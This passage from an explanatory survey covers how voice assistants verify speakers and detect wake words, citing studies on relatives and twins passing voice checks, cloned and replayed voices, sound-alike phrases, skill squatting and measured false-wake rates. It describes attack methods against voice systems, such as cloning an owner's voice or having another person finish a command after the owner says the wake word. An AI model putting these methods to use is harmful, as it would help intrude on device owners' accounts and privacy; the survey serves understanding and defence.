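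These results come from laboratory models only, and the attack worked poorly outside the conditions it was built for. One set of recordings matched about 90 per cent of women on the model used to create them, but only 3 to 6 per cent on three other models, about the same as unaltered recordings. When the researchers simulated playing the recordings through a loudspeaker into a microphone, the match rate fell from about 90 per cent to 9 per cent.

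Some recordings designed for playback still matched 39 per cent of women after simulated playback, but they did no better on other models. Recordings from a voice-cloning program worked better on other models. In a small test, they matched 39 per cent of women on the model they were made for and 13 to 30 per cent on the other three.

The models were also weak by current standards, with equal error rates of about 9 to 11 per cent on clips of two to three seconds. Marras and colleagues showed that a threshold set for a 1 per cent error rate does not guarantee that rate against a voice designed to match many speakers. They did not show that a commercial assistant would accept such a voice.

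### Relatives and twins

The people most likely to pick up someone's phone are often relatives, who may share the owner's vocal tract shape and accent. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) tested three laboratory models on YouTube recordings of 592 public figures, with 247 known family relationships among them. It counted relatives as impostors, which is how a phone should treat them.

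| Model | Equal error rate against unrelated speakers | Equal error rate against relatives |
|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 17.5% | 21.4% |

The table understates how much more often a relative passes than a stranger, because each equal error rate uses its own threshold, while a phone has to use one threshold for everybody. If a company set ReDimNet's threshold using strangers alone, the system would accept 5.3 per cent of strangers and refuse the owner equally often. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same threshold would accept about 17 per cent of relatives, more than three times the rate for strangers.

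An ordinary test would not show this. When Mishra and Kinnunen pooled all the impostors, ReDimNet's equal error rate was 5.4 per cent, barely above its rate for strangers, because only 3.4 per cent of the impostor comparisons involved relatives. In a family home, nearly all such comparisons may involve relatives.

Two sisters or two brothers were harder to tell apart than a brother and a sister. This fits the results for strangers, where gender made a large difference. Two sisters close in age would therefore probably be harder to tell apart than the brother and sister whose phones wake to each other's voices.

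The absolute rates may not apply to a phone. The models sometimes had to match a speaker to a recording made when they were much younger, whereas a phone can update its profile. The public figures also did not say a fixed phrase. The difference between the rates for relatives and strangers is better evidence than either rate alone.

Identical twins are harder still to tell apart. In *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*, Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024) recorded ten pairs of male identical twins in Brazil, in conversation with each other and in interviews. They used a modern open-source system to compare the voices in samples of 5 to 30 seconds. Including comparisons between twins reduced the system's overall accuracy, even though these were only ten of the 190 possible pairings. Longer samples helped, and some pairs of twins were much more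 alike than others.

Cavalcanti and colleagues also review older experiments with more people. In one, with 49 pairs of identical twins, the equal error rate was about 10 per cent for five seconds of speech and 5 per cent for a minute. Adjusting the scores against those of other speakers reduced the errors significantly. In the largest, with 167 pairs, systems had more trouble with identical twins than with unrelated people, and with women than with men.

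*Automatic speaker recognition of spanish siblings* (2015) covered 54 Spanish speakers: 24 identical twins, ten non-identical twins, eight other siblings and 12 unrelated people. According to Cavalcanti and colleagues, identical twins' voices were the most similar, followed by those of non-identical twins, other siblings and unrelated speakers. The order suggests that inherited anatomy matters, although the groups were small and closer relatives also tend to grow up with the same speech habits.

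All of these samples were longer than a wake word, so identical twins would probably be at least as hard to tell apart by "Hey Siri" alone.

Twins have also defeated a real product. The Conversation reported that a BBC journalist used his twin brother's voice to break into his own voice-protected bank account. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and a bank's system may differ greatly from an assistant's.

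### People who share a home

On a shared speaker, the wrong voice can belong to another enrolled person as well as to a guest. Addy and colleagues measured how often their system confused enrolled people, using the same 20 simulated households in which they tested guests. With eight people enrolled, the system picked the right member 96.6 per cent of the time, so it would have used somebody else's profile for about one request in 30. With 20 enrolled, the figure was about one in 20.

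A stricter threshold does less to prevent the assistant from confusing household members than to keep out guests. If a teenager's voice scores 0.72 against her sister's profile and 0.70 against her own, both profiles pass a threshold of 0.6, and the assistant picks her sister's because it scores higher. Raising the threshold to 0.71 would not correct the error, because her sister's profile would still pass.

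Researchers build simulated households from public recordings, and how they choose the members affects the result. People who live together tend to share accents and surroundings, so randomly chosen people are too easy to tell apart. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* therefore also includes "hard" households built from similar voices.

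The test can also mislead when speakers are recorded in different surroundings. A system can tell a person recorded in a television studio from one recorded on a street partly by the background. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) raises this objection to randomly paired YouTube recordings and adds a second collection in which all members of a household speak in the same simulated room.

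None of these studies recorded a real family on its own smart speaker, so there is still no measurement of how often a son passes as his father on a shared Echo, HomePod or Google speaker. Relatives fool laboratory models more often than strangers do, so the rate is probably higher than the companies' general figures suggest. But an assistant that keeps updating its profiles may do better than those models.

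The study closest to a household test used real devices but did not involve a family. In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues (2026) set up a HomePod Mini, an Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini in a quiet living room. Before anyone had enrolled, the devices behaved much as the companies' own rules would suggest. The Echo accepted an order, and the Google device disclosed private information, even about the owner's contacts, while the HomePod withheld it.

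After the owner enrolled, the three devices refused sensitive requests from other people who said the wake word themselves. But they checked only the voice that said the wake word, so if the owner said "Alexa" and somebody else finished the sentence, the device treated the whole request as the owner's. A child can therefore pass by calling out an order after a parent has said the wake word, even if the child sounds nothing like the parent.

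Because of this result, every error rate for assistants that work this way needs a caveat. A test of how often a stranger's "Hey Siri" passes does not count the cases where the owner says the wake word and a stranger gives the command.

### Recordings

A stricter threshold does little to stop a good recording or a good clone. In the test by Shirvanian and colleagues, all five phone apps accepted every recording of their owner saying the pass phrase. One of them, Rose, had rejected every stranger.

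Rose also offered a mode in which the owner had to read out a random four-digit number. The researchers rearranged recordings of the owner saying individual digits and succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts. A simpler version of the same attack had failed every time in their pilot study, so Rose may have had some protection against recordings.

In the living-room tests, however, ordinary playback of the owner's voice did not activate the HomePod. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues suspected that Apple had added some protection against recordings. They inferred this from the device's behaviour, so the loudspeaker or the audio file's compression may instead have changed the voice enough to lower its score.

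### Synthetic copies

Shirvanian and colleagues also made synthetic copies of each participant's voice from a few minutes of speech, and the five apps accepted 96 to 98 per cent of them. In the pilot study, which tested lower-quality copies on six apps, five apps accepted none and one accepted 10 per cent. The earlier copies therefore failed more because of their quality than because of the apps' strength.

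The Alexa test gave similar results. Even the cruder commands, which would not have fooled a human listener, reached the highest confidence level for 19 of 20 profiles. Alexa also correctly identified the request in 169 of these 180 commands. A command has to pass checks on both the voice and the words, and most of these did.

He and colleagues estimated that about half of such commands would succeed if the attacker had only 30 seconds of unrelated speech by the victim, and 80 per cent with four minutes. When the victim's speech lacked a sound they needed, the researchers took it from the two voices that had matched other profiles best. Some of the success with short samples may therefore have come from those two voices rather than from imitating the victim.

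Newer evidence from real devices is more reassuring but harder to interpret. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues ran 50 trials each with the owner's real voice, a cloned male voice and a cloned female voice. The devices recognised the owner every time. They made two mistakes with the female clone and one with the male clone, and the researchers concluded that the devices had rejected the vast majority of synthetic attempts.

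The published percentages do not quite match those counts. Two errors in 50 trials would be 96 per cent accuracy and one would be 98 per cent, but the paper reports 98 and 99. More importantly, a man's voice and a woman's voice can hardly both have been close copies of the same owner's voice. The test therefore shows that the devices rarely accept a synthetic voice just because it sounds human, but it is weaker evidence that they would reject a good copy of their owner's voice.

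The difference from the earlier studies could have several causes. The companies may have improved their checks since 2019, and the sound in the living room had to travel through the air, unlike the audio in the Alexa test. The clones may also have sounded less like the owner. Deciding between these explanations would require testing the same clones of enrolled users' voices on several current devices.

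People are unlikely to notice a fake voice that a device has accepted. In a preliminary listening test by Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues, participants did only slightly better than chance at telling modern synthetic voices from real ones. Someone in the next room who hears a clone of the owner's voice ask for a calendar may assume that the owner has come home.

In the living-room tests, whether an impostor got in seemed to depend more on the voice than on luck. In more than 100 additional trials, each device either always accepted a given voice or always rejected it. The three exceptions all came from the runs of 50 trials. If other assistants are as consistent, a 5 per cent acceptance rate means that a few impostors will get in almost every time they try, while most will almost never get in.

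## Why do sound-alike words and near-miss commands get through?

A phone can wake when nobody has said "Hey Siri" because its detector measures how well a short stretch of sound fits the phrase, without identifying the words spoken. If the fit is good enough, the phone wakes. "Are you serious" contains all the sounds of "Siri" in the right order, so it can fit better than a real "Hey Siri" spoken beside a running tap. Once the device is awake, a misheard command may still match something the assistant can do.

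### How a detector scores a phrase

In 2017 Apple published the design of its "Hey Siri" detector. The microphone takes 16,000 readings a second, and software turns them into frames, each describing the frequencies present in about a hundredth of a second. A neural network takes in about 20 frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, and outputs a probability for each of about 20 classes of sound: the beginnings, middles and ends of the sounds in "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech.

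The detector then adds up the evidence in the order of the phrase:

F(i, t) = max{ F(i, t−1) + s(i), F(i−1, t−1) + m(i−1) } + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the best total so far for a speaker who has reached position i in the phrase by frame t, and q(i, t) is the logarithm of the network's probability for the sound at that position. At each frame, the speaker either stays on the same sound, with penalty s, or moves to the next, with penalty m. Apple based these penalties on how long people usually spend on each sound, so the detector can allow for someone who drawls.

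A speaker's path has to pass through every position, but it doesn't need a high score at each one, so a few excellent matches can make up for poor ones. The invented figures below show this effect. In this simplified example, "Hey Siri" has six sounds of equal length, and there are no penalties for staying at a position or moving on.

| What somebody says | Probability given to each of the six sounds | Average log score |
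|---|---|---|
| "Hey Siri" in a quiet room | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| "Are you serious", clearly | 0.05 for the first two, 0.9 for the other four | −1.07 |
| "Hey Siri" beside a running tap | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Something unrelated | 0.05 | −3.00 |

A threshold of −1.0 rejects the sound-alike "are you serious" but also rejects the owner speaking at the sink. A threshold of −1.3 accepts both. No single threshold accepts the owner and rejects the sound-alike.

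Americans pronounce the first vowel of "Siri" either as in "serious" or as in "Syria", so Apple built the detector to accept both. This makes the detector more likely to mistake similar-sounding words for "Siri". Apple later gave "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as examples of phrases that can wake a phone by mistake.

### A second chance after a near miss

Apple's detector uses two thresholds. A score above the higher one wakes the phone. A score between the two does not, but it makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, because the owner may have said "Hey Siri" without being detected. People tend to repeat themselves when a device doesn't respond, and the second attempt then succeeds even if they speak no more clearly.

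With thresholds of −1.0 and −1.3 in the example above, the owner at the sink gets through on the second try. Somebody who says "Are you serious?" twice in an argument also gets through, because the detector responds to the first near miss in the same way whoever caused it. Apple reported that the mechanism made Siri significantly easier to use without adding too many false activations, because the sensitive state is short.

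Amazon has also varied its threshold depending on what the device is doing. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained access to the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it scored possible wake words from 0 to 1. The Echo normally woke above 0.57, but above 0.43 while it was playing music or handling a call. It classed scores from 0.1 up to the threshold as near misses, and did not light up or send any audio to Amazon for them.

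### Measuring how alike two phrases are

An edit distance gives a rough prediction of which phrases will cause trouble. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of sounds into another. Turning "Hey Siri" into "my cereal" takes four:

| "Hey Siri" | h | ay | s | i | r | ee | – | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"my cereal"** | m | eye | s | i | r | ee | uh | l |
| **Change** | substitute | substitute | none | none | none | none | insert | insert |

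A plain count treats all changes as equally serious, but a detector does not. Extra sounds before or after the phrase do little harm to its score, whereas a missing or wrong sound leaves a position in the phrase with poor evidence. Schönherr and colleagues therefore weighted the changes:

distance = (s × substitutions + d × deletions + i × insertions) / N

N is the number of sounds in the wake phrase. The researchers played 50,000 English words, in ten synthetic voices, to smart speakers. They then looked for weights that would rank the words that woke a speaker as close to its wake word, and settled on 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and only 0.24 for an insertion. For "my cereal", the distance is (2 × 1.46 + 2 × 0.24) / 6, or about 0.57.

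| Compared with "Hey Siri" | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Plain count | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my cereal" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| "are you serious" | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.65 |
| "in Syria today" | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0.69 |
| "Hey, Tom" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.95 |

By an unweighted count of differences, "Hey, Tom" is as close to "Hey Siri" as "my cereal" is, and closer than "are you serious". The weighted distance ranks "Hey, Tom" as the farthest of the three because it lacks the sounds of "Siri". Schönherr and colleagues found that "my cereal" woke a HomePod.

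These calculations treat every sound alike, but the researchers' full method gave each sound its own weight. They took recordings of words, changed one sound in the written pronunciation, and measured how much the change lowered a speech recogniser's match score. An average change has a weight of 1, and a hard-to-notice change has a lower weight. If swapping "ay" for "eye" had a weight of 0.5, the distance for "my cereal" would fall to about 0.45.

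The weights helped with most wake words. Of the 100 words ranked closest to "Alexa", nine woke the Echo when ranked by a plain count and 24 when ranked by the full method. For "Computer", also an Echo wake word, the number rose from 17 to 32. For Microsoft's "Cortana", it fell from 13 to 10. Even at best, about two-thirds of the closest words failed to wake the device, so a short distance makes a word worth testing but does not show that it will work.

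Some words that seem unlike "Alexa" also wake the device. *LeakyPick* (2020) lists 89 words that woke an Echo Dot in tests with synthetic speech, some on all ten attempts and others on only two. By the study's measure, 52 of them were three or more changes away from "Alexa". A few are easy to explain. For example, "alexipharmic" begins with nearly the whole wake word, and its remaining syllables count as changes even though the detector can respond before they are spoken. "Barranca" is harder to explain because it woke the Echo every time but shares little with "Alexa" beyond a "k" sound and a final vowel.

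The best-known sound-alike is "cocaine noodles", which Google's assistant often took for "OK Google". Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues used the phrase as the title of their 2015 paper, *Cocaine Noodles*, but mention it only in a footnote and credit other people with noticing it. It worked because it contains six of the eight sounds in "OK Google" in the same order. With two substitutions and three insertions, the formula gives a distance of about 0.46.

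In the paper's own experiments, Vaidya and colleagues instead distorted recordings of commands until people had difficulty understanding them but Google's speech recogniser could still transcribe them. A listener might mistake the distorted commands for electronic noise, but would recognise "cocaine noodles" as speech.

### The second check, and what it comes too late to stop

A detector that runs all day has to be small, or it would drain the battery. In the first iPhones with an always-on "Hey Siri", a low-power chip ran a network with five layers of 32 units. If the network's score was high enough, the chip woke the main processor, which checked the same sound with a larger network of five layers of 192 units. The Apple Watch had too little power for two stages, so it ran one medium-sized detector, and only after the wearer raised a wrist.

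The first stage has to be lenient because a later stage can reject a false wake but can't recover a request that the first stage rejected. In 2017, if both stages accepted the phrase, the iPhone sent the audio to Apple, where the main speech recogniser could recognise the phrase as "Hey Seriously" and put the phone back to sleep.

Apple now does this work on the device if the hardware is recent enough, and also examines the rest of the sentence. One check measures how many transcriptions of the audio are plausible. A real request usually produces one that is clearly the most likely, while noise or a sound-alike produces several close alternatives. Apple does not rely on the most likely transcription alone, because a recogniser trained on many requests to Siri tends to "hallucinate" the trigger phrase. Another check looks for sentences that mention Siri without addressing it, such as "I never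 use Siri in the car".

An Echo starts sending audio before Amazon's servers finish the second check for the wake word. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, the servers took one to two seconds to reject a false wake and stop the stream. By then the Echo had uploaded at least that much audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the servers also accepted the false wake, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

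The servers also accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly woken a speaker, though the share varied with the wake word. Microsoft's servers did much better, accepting only 8 of 197, but this partly reflects how many poor matches its speaker had sent them. A Xiaomi smart speaker seemed to upload near misses too, without turning on its light. These tests date from 2019 and 2020, and the companies may have changed their software since.

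### Shorter wake words and sensitivity settings

Since iOS 17, most Apple devices have responded to "Siri" as well as "Hey Siri". Apple calls the shorter phrase "phonetically challenging", and the distance formula shows why. "Serious" contains every sound of "Siri" and adds two more, so its distance is 2 × 0.24 / 4, or 0.12, less than a fifth of the distance between "are you serious" and "Hey Siri". The exact figure is unreliable because the weights were fitted to older wake words, but dropping "Hey" does remove two sounds that a sound-alike would otherwise have to match.

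*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) also attributes the weakness of "Alexa" to its short length. It used a computer search to generate sound-alikes and found Alexa the most vulnerable of the assistants tested, while the two-word phrases for Google and Siri were less vulnerable. The best sound-alikes still woke all three assistants every time, and some were so close to the real phrase that they might have fooled a person too.

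Schönherr and colleagues concluded that a wake word's susceptibility to false triggers depends on how closely it resembles common words, as well as on its length. They found fewer words that set off "Echo" than "Hey Cortana", even though "Echo" is shorter. The resemblance varies by language. *Dàgē*, Mandarin for "big brother", often sets off smart speakers that use "Echo" as their wake word, and "Amazon" resembles the German *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts.

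Better engineering can't remove all of this difference because, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024), even an ideal detector would do worse on some wake words than on others. The paper proposes a way to estimate the difference before a company chooses a word, although a real detector's performance also depends greatly on its design and training. Companies have often had other priorities when choosing. "OK Google", for example, advertises a brand, though Amazon wanted a word that people rarely say and liked the "x" in "Alexa".

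Google lets owners of most of its speakers and displays adjust the threshold. 9to5Google describes a slider with five steps, from "Least sensitive" to "Most sensitive". Google suggests lowering the sensitivity if similar sounds often wake the device, and raising it if the device misses requests, for instance in a noisy room. A family with both problems can use the slider to reduce only one of them.

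Google warns that the sensitivity setting applies to everyone who uses the device. If a father lowers it because the television keeps waking the speaker, his softly spoken daughter may have to repeat herself. The setting also doesn't keep guests out, because it affects only how closely speech must match the wake phrase.

### Listening without a wake word

Amazon launched Follow-Up Mode in 2018. According to TechRadar, an Echo kept listening for about five more seconds after answering, so its owner could make another request without saying "Alexa" again. MacRumors (2018) reported that Amazon designed the mode to respond only to real requests and ignore background noise, and that people could end the conversation by saying "Thank you" or "Stop".

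During those seconds, the wake-word detector offers no protection, so the software has to determine from the speech itself whether somebody is addressing the device. This is harder than recognising one fixed phrase. For example, if a woman who has just set a timer tells her son to turn the music down, her sentence is also a valid command to the Echo.

Alexa+ has made listening without a wake word more common. In Follow Up Mode, a light or other visual signal shows when people can speak without the wake word, and they can turn the mode off, according to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*. Some Echo Show devices, which have screens and cameras, also let people interrupt Alexa without the wake word if they are in view and facing the screen. Facing the screen is some evidence that a person means to address the device, but they may only be reading a recipe on it.

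Follow-up listening may also weaken the voice check. In the living-room tests described earlier, the devices checked only the voice that said the wake word. If a device handles follow-up requests the same way, it will treat anyone who speaks next as the owner.

### When the assistant mishears the command

An assistant has to choose among the things it can do, so it can often recover the right request from imperfect speech, as Alexa usually did with the crudely spliced commands in the 2024 test. Because of this tolerance, a wrong transcript can also lead to a valid action.

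Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, measured how predictable these mistakes were. They used recordings of 188 words spoken by 60 Americans and played each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9 per cent correctly. Isolated words are harder to recognise than whole requests, which provide context. But Alexa got 24 of the words wrong more than half the time, and most often replaced each with the same wrong word. In ten cases the two words differed by a single sound. For example, "coal" became "call", "dime" became "time" and "luck" became "lock".

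An attacker could exploit this by publishing a skill under the name that Alexa was likely to recognize instead. Kumar and colleagues built 27 pairs of test skills and played requests for one skill in each pair, using speakers whose recordings had not been used to choose the names. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the pairs. Requests for "Coal" opened "Call" every time. The researchers suspected that Alexa made more mistakes when opening skills than in free transcription because it was choosing from a shorter list of possible names.

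In one of the two failures, Alexa treated a misheard name as a command. The researchers expected "Loud" to open a skill named "Louder", but Alexa raised the volume instead, because "louder" is also its built-in command for that.

Some mistakes depended on the speaker's accent. Alexa opened "Feed" instead of "Fade" in 59 per cent of attempts by people from the Mid-Atlantic states, compared with 15 per cent overall. An attacker could therefore choose a name that would mostly misdirect users from one region.

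Kumar and colleagues tested their skills privately, so no customers opened them by accident. They also found 381 pairs of skills with confusable names in Amazon's public store. One customer who wanted facts about the rock band Phish complained of getting facts about fish. The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name to deceive.

Later work suggests the problem is hard to fix by filtering skills. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* analysed 90,194 skills and found that a developer could publish one under any company's name and change the code behind it after Amazon approved it. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence on data from 116 users. The defence secured about 91 per cent of the skills a user would need, but its false acceptance rate was about 20 per cent.

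Amazon says customers can now open some skills without remembering their names. This gives an attacker less to gain from a name that sounds like a rival's, but it also leaves more of the choice of skill to Alexa. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* explains that Alexa now asks a question when it doesn't understand a request. That should help with a garbled sentence, but it is less likely to help when "loud" becomes "louder", because the mistaken version also makes sense.

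### Whose sound-alikes a voice check can stop

Vaidya and colleagues noted in 2015 that Siri and Google's assistant did not distinguish their owners' commands from anyone else's. A stranger who said "cocaine noodles" near an Android phone could therefore wake it. On a phone that now also checks the speaker's voice, the phrase may still trigger the wake-word detector, but the stranger's voice probably won't match the owner's.

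A voice check does little to stop sound-alike phrases spoken by the owner, because the voice is the right one. The different words in "Where's my cereal?" may lower the owner's score slightly, but the check is supposed to ignore differences in wording, and the better it does so, the more reliably it will let these phrases through.

Nayak and colleagues' personalised word detector might in principle help separate the owner's "Hey Siri" from the owner's "my cereal", but the improvement they reported was fewer missed activations.

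Speaker verification helps even less on a shared smart speaker. If a guest says "a lesson" and an Echo mistakes it for "Alexa", the Echo starts sending audio regardless of the result of the voice check. And when the owner asks for one skill and Alexa opens another with a similar name, the voice check correctly matches the owner, so it doesn't prevent the mistake.

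## How often do assistants wake by mistake?

The largest published tests played television and other recorded speech to smart speakers for days at a time. The worst devices woke by mistake every few hours, and the best went more than a day between false wakes. These tests date from 2019 and 2020, and nobody seems to have published comparable counts for the assistants on sale now. None of the main studies measured the rate in ordinary homes or tested devices with an owner's voice enrolled.

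### Twelve television series

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix programmes to seven smart speakers: a Google Home Mini, a HomePod, four Echo Dots from two generations, and an Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. The 12 series, including *The Big Bang Theory*, *The West Wing* and *Narcos*, contained more than a million words of dialogue. The researchers played everything twice in Boston and twice in London, though the Invoke was on sale only in the United States.

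The researchers kept the speakers in a cabinet insulated from outside noise and filmed the lights that come on when a device wakes. They also checked the recording logs that Amazon and Google give customers, and looked for bursts of network traffic. Where a log existed, it matched the video for at least 96 per cent of false wakes. On four occasions a speaker lit up but the log had no entry, and on three of those the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio anyway. An owner who reads the log will therefore see nearly every false wake, but perhaps not all.

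To exclude real wake words, the researchers searched the subtitles within 20 seconds of each activation. In Boston, the Invoke woke by mistake at 54 different moments, a second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" at 53, and the HomePod at 51. The Echo Dots set to "Alexa" woke much less often.

The project's web page gives rates of about 0.4 false wakes an hour for the highest counts. That matches the number of different moments that woke a device divided by 134 hours, but the programmes were played to each device twice. If no moment woke a device both times, the rate per hour of playing time was 0.2. The true rate is between 0.2 and 0.4, or one false wake every two and a half to five hours.

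The paper's best-known figure, 0.95 false wakes an hour, is for the Echo Dot set to "Echo" during *Riverdale* and is based on only about ten wakes. It is the highest rate among 132 combinations of device, wake word and series, so chance probably helped raise it. Dubois and colleagues' web page gives the same rate for the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, but the paper gives the Mini's highest rate as 0.60, during *The Big Bang Theory*.

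### Nineteen times a day

Many news reports used different numbers, from a preliminary release in February 2020. In it, Dubois and colleagues gave average rates of 1.5 to 19 activations a day, depending on the device, and described activations lasting 20 to 43 seconds. Fortune's *smart speakers* page carried a headline that speakers could record by mistake "nearly 20 times per day on average", but 19 was the average for the worst device, not for smart speakers in general.

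The researchers later improved their analysis and replaced these findings. At the final rates, the worst devices would wake about five to ten times in 24 hours of continuous television. They now treat the 43-second activations as outliers because each happened in only one run of the experiment.

Most false wakes in the final paper were short. Half of the HomePod's lasted about four seconds or less, but one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough for about 20 words at the programmes' average pace. The longest tenth lasted at least nine seconds on the Google Home Mini and at least eight on the Echo Dot set to "Echo".

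### The same sound, a different result

Dubois and colleagues replayed each triggering moment ten more times, or twice for the Invoke. Most moments woke a given device in fewer than a quarter of all runs, which usually means once or twice in 12. But about a fifth of the Google Home Mini's false wakes, and 18 per cent of the HomePod's, recurred in more than three-quarters of the runs.

A recording reaches the device slightly differently each time it is played, because the loudspeaker and the microphone add noise. A phrase that scores close to the threshold can wake the device on one playing and not on the next, so no test of this kind is sure to find every trigger. If a line of dialogue has a one in ten chance of waking a speaker, a test that plays it twice will miss it 81 per cent of the time.

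Some moments that woke an Echo Dot in both original runs rarely did so three months later. The researchers suspected that Amazon's software was adapting to what it picked up, possibly by building profiles of the voices. Part of the decline could be chance, since some moments may have woken the device in both runs by luck. But chance should have affected every brand, and the decline was clearest on the Echo Dots. An ordinary software update could also explain it.

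Most of the Echo Dot set-ups in London shared no false wakes with their counterparts in Boston, and even the Google Home Mini shared only five. Nearly every device woke more often in Boston, except the Echo Dots set to "Amazon". Many triggers work only occasionally, so two tests would share few of them even under identical conditions. The cabinets and rooms also differed, and the devices may have run different software. Schönherr and colleagues found separate American and British wake-word models on an Echo, so software probably accounts for some of the difference on Amazon's devices.

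### Thirteen days of audio

In the same study as their distance formula for sound-alikes, Schönherr and colleagues counted false wakes on 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. Seven worked in English, three in Mandarin and one in German. The researchers played them 13 samples of 24 hours each, taken from television series, American news broadcasts and collections of recorded speech. Light sensors taped over the speakers' indicator lights recorded each activation.

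The researchers played every sample twice, then replayed a ten-second clip of each suspected trigger ten times to confirm it. Two reviewers discarded any clip that contained the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

| Wake word | False wakes in 312 hours of audio | Per 100 hours | In 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 198 | 63 | 1 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 32 | 1 |
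| "Computer" (Echo Dot) | 80 | 26 | 3 |
| "Amazon" (Echo Dot) | 67 | 21 | 10 |
| "Echo" (Echo Dot) | 43 | 14 | 0 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 7 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The last column comes from recordings of real meals, each with four people in somebody's home, and is the closest in either study to ordinary family conversation. The seven wake words produced 23 false wakes in that sample, compared with an average of 41 in the others. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the lower number to the diners speaking fewer words. Google's assistant was an exception, with nearly a third of its false wakes in the dinner-party recordings, but seven events are too few to conclude much from.

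The Mandarin and German smart speakers woke only 24 times in total on the English audio. Changing the language of the audio could also reduce false wakes for an English wake word. "Computer" caused nine false wakes during *Modern Family* in English but only one when the researchers played the same episodes dubbed into German. "Amazon" caused 12 in English and 13 in German.

Men's and women's voices caused similar numbers of false wakes. About six hours of noise without speech caused no false wakes, but a ringing telephone in one series woke the "Amazon" device, and a car horn in another woke the "Alexa" device.

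Schönherr and colleagues estimated that the companies' servers wrongly accepted about half of these triggers. They could not see the servers' decisions for every brand, so they assumed that a server had accepted the wake word if the device's light stayed on for at least two seconds, and also used spoken replies and the pattern of the lights. Their project page gives examples of both results. In *Game of Thrones*, "a letter" passed as "Alexa" on both the device and the server, whereas "we like some privacy" woke the device but was rejected by the server.

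The project page and the 2020 preprint report more than 1,000 triggers. The later journal version by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2022), *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*, reports a published collection of more than 350 verified triggers. Neither total measures how often assistants wake by mistake, since the researchers also searched for triggers deliberately.

### Two studies, two rankings

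The two studies differ on which devices and wake words cause the fewest false wakes. The HomePod had one of the highest counts in Boston, equivalent to 38 per 100 hours of audio, but the lowest count of any English-language device in the German laboratory, at three. Among Amazon's wake words, "Echo" caused the most false wakes and "Alexa" the fewest on the second-generation Echo Dot in Boston, but Schönherr and colleagues found the reverse on third-generation devices.

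The results differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Dubois and colleagues included moments that woke a device only once. Schönherr and colleagues kept only those that woke it again during ten replays, and a trigger with a one in ten chance of waking the device on each replay would fail all ten about a third of the time. The HomePod's triggers were less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's in the second study, so this requirement probably removed more of them. The studies also used different programmes, rooms and software versions. The only consistent result is that Cortana woke the most.

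### What people were saying

The table gives examples of phrases that woke each assistant. All the examples from Dubois and colleagues recurred in at least three runs.

| Wake word | Schönherr and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | "a letter", "unacceptable" | "I messed up", "I care about" |
| "Amazon" | "and the zone" | "life goes on", "want some water?" |
| "Echo" | "tobacco" | "head coach", "pickle" |
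| "Computer" | "Peter" | "nuclear accident", "going camping" |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | "OK, cool" | "I don't like the cold" |
| "Hey Siri" | "a city", "Hey Jerry" | "I'm sorry", "Hi, Mrs. Kim" |
| "Cortana" | "Montana" | "courtesy", "take a break" |

Some false wakes have an obvious resemblance to the wake word, but in many, Dubois and colleagues saw no clear similarity. The patterns they found among the repeatable false wakes are very broad. For "Echo", the pattern is a vowel combined with a "k" or "g" sound, which describes very many English words. If an Echo Dot woke for all of them, it would have woken far more than 53 times in a million words.

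The researchers read many of the subtitles aloud and could not wake the devices, so the actor's tone and accent, the background music and the room's acoustics must matter as well as the words. *Narcos* caused the most false wakes relative to its amount of dialogue, many of them during Spanish conversations. Mumbled or sung lines also caused false wakes. Subtitles can mislead because they do not show how the actor pronounced the words or exactly which syllable woke the device.

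Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that companies had programmed their devices to detect secret wake words unrelated to the real ones. The devices often didn't wake even when a character said the real wake word. "Computer" occurred 60 times in the subtitles but woke an Echo Dot only 12 times. The researchers took this as a sign that Amazon tries to keep its devices from responding to the word when nobody is addressing them. Echo Dots still woke by mistake to "going camping".

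### Real voices and machine-made words

Schönherr and colleagues had used synthetic voices to test phrases that might be mistaken for Amazon's four wake words. In *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) asked people to record at home the 89 phrases that had woken the assistant. After discarding incomplete submissions, he had 5,251 recordings by 76 people, most of whom were not native speakers of English. He played them to an Echo Dot from about a metre away.

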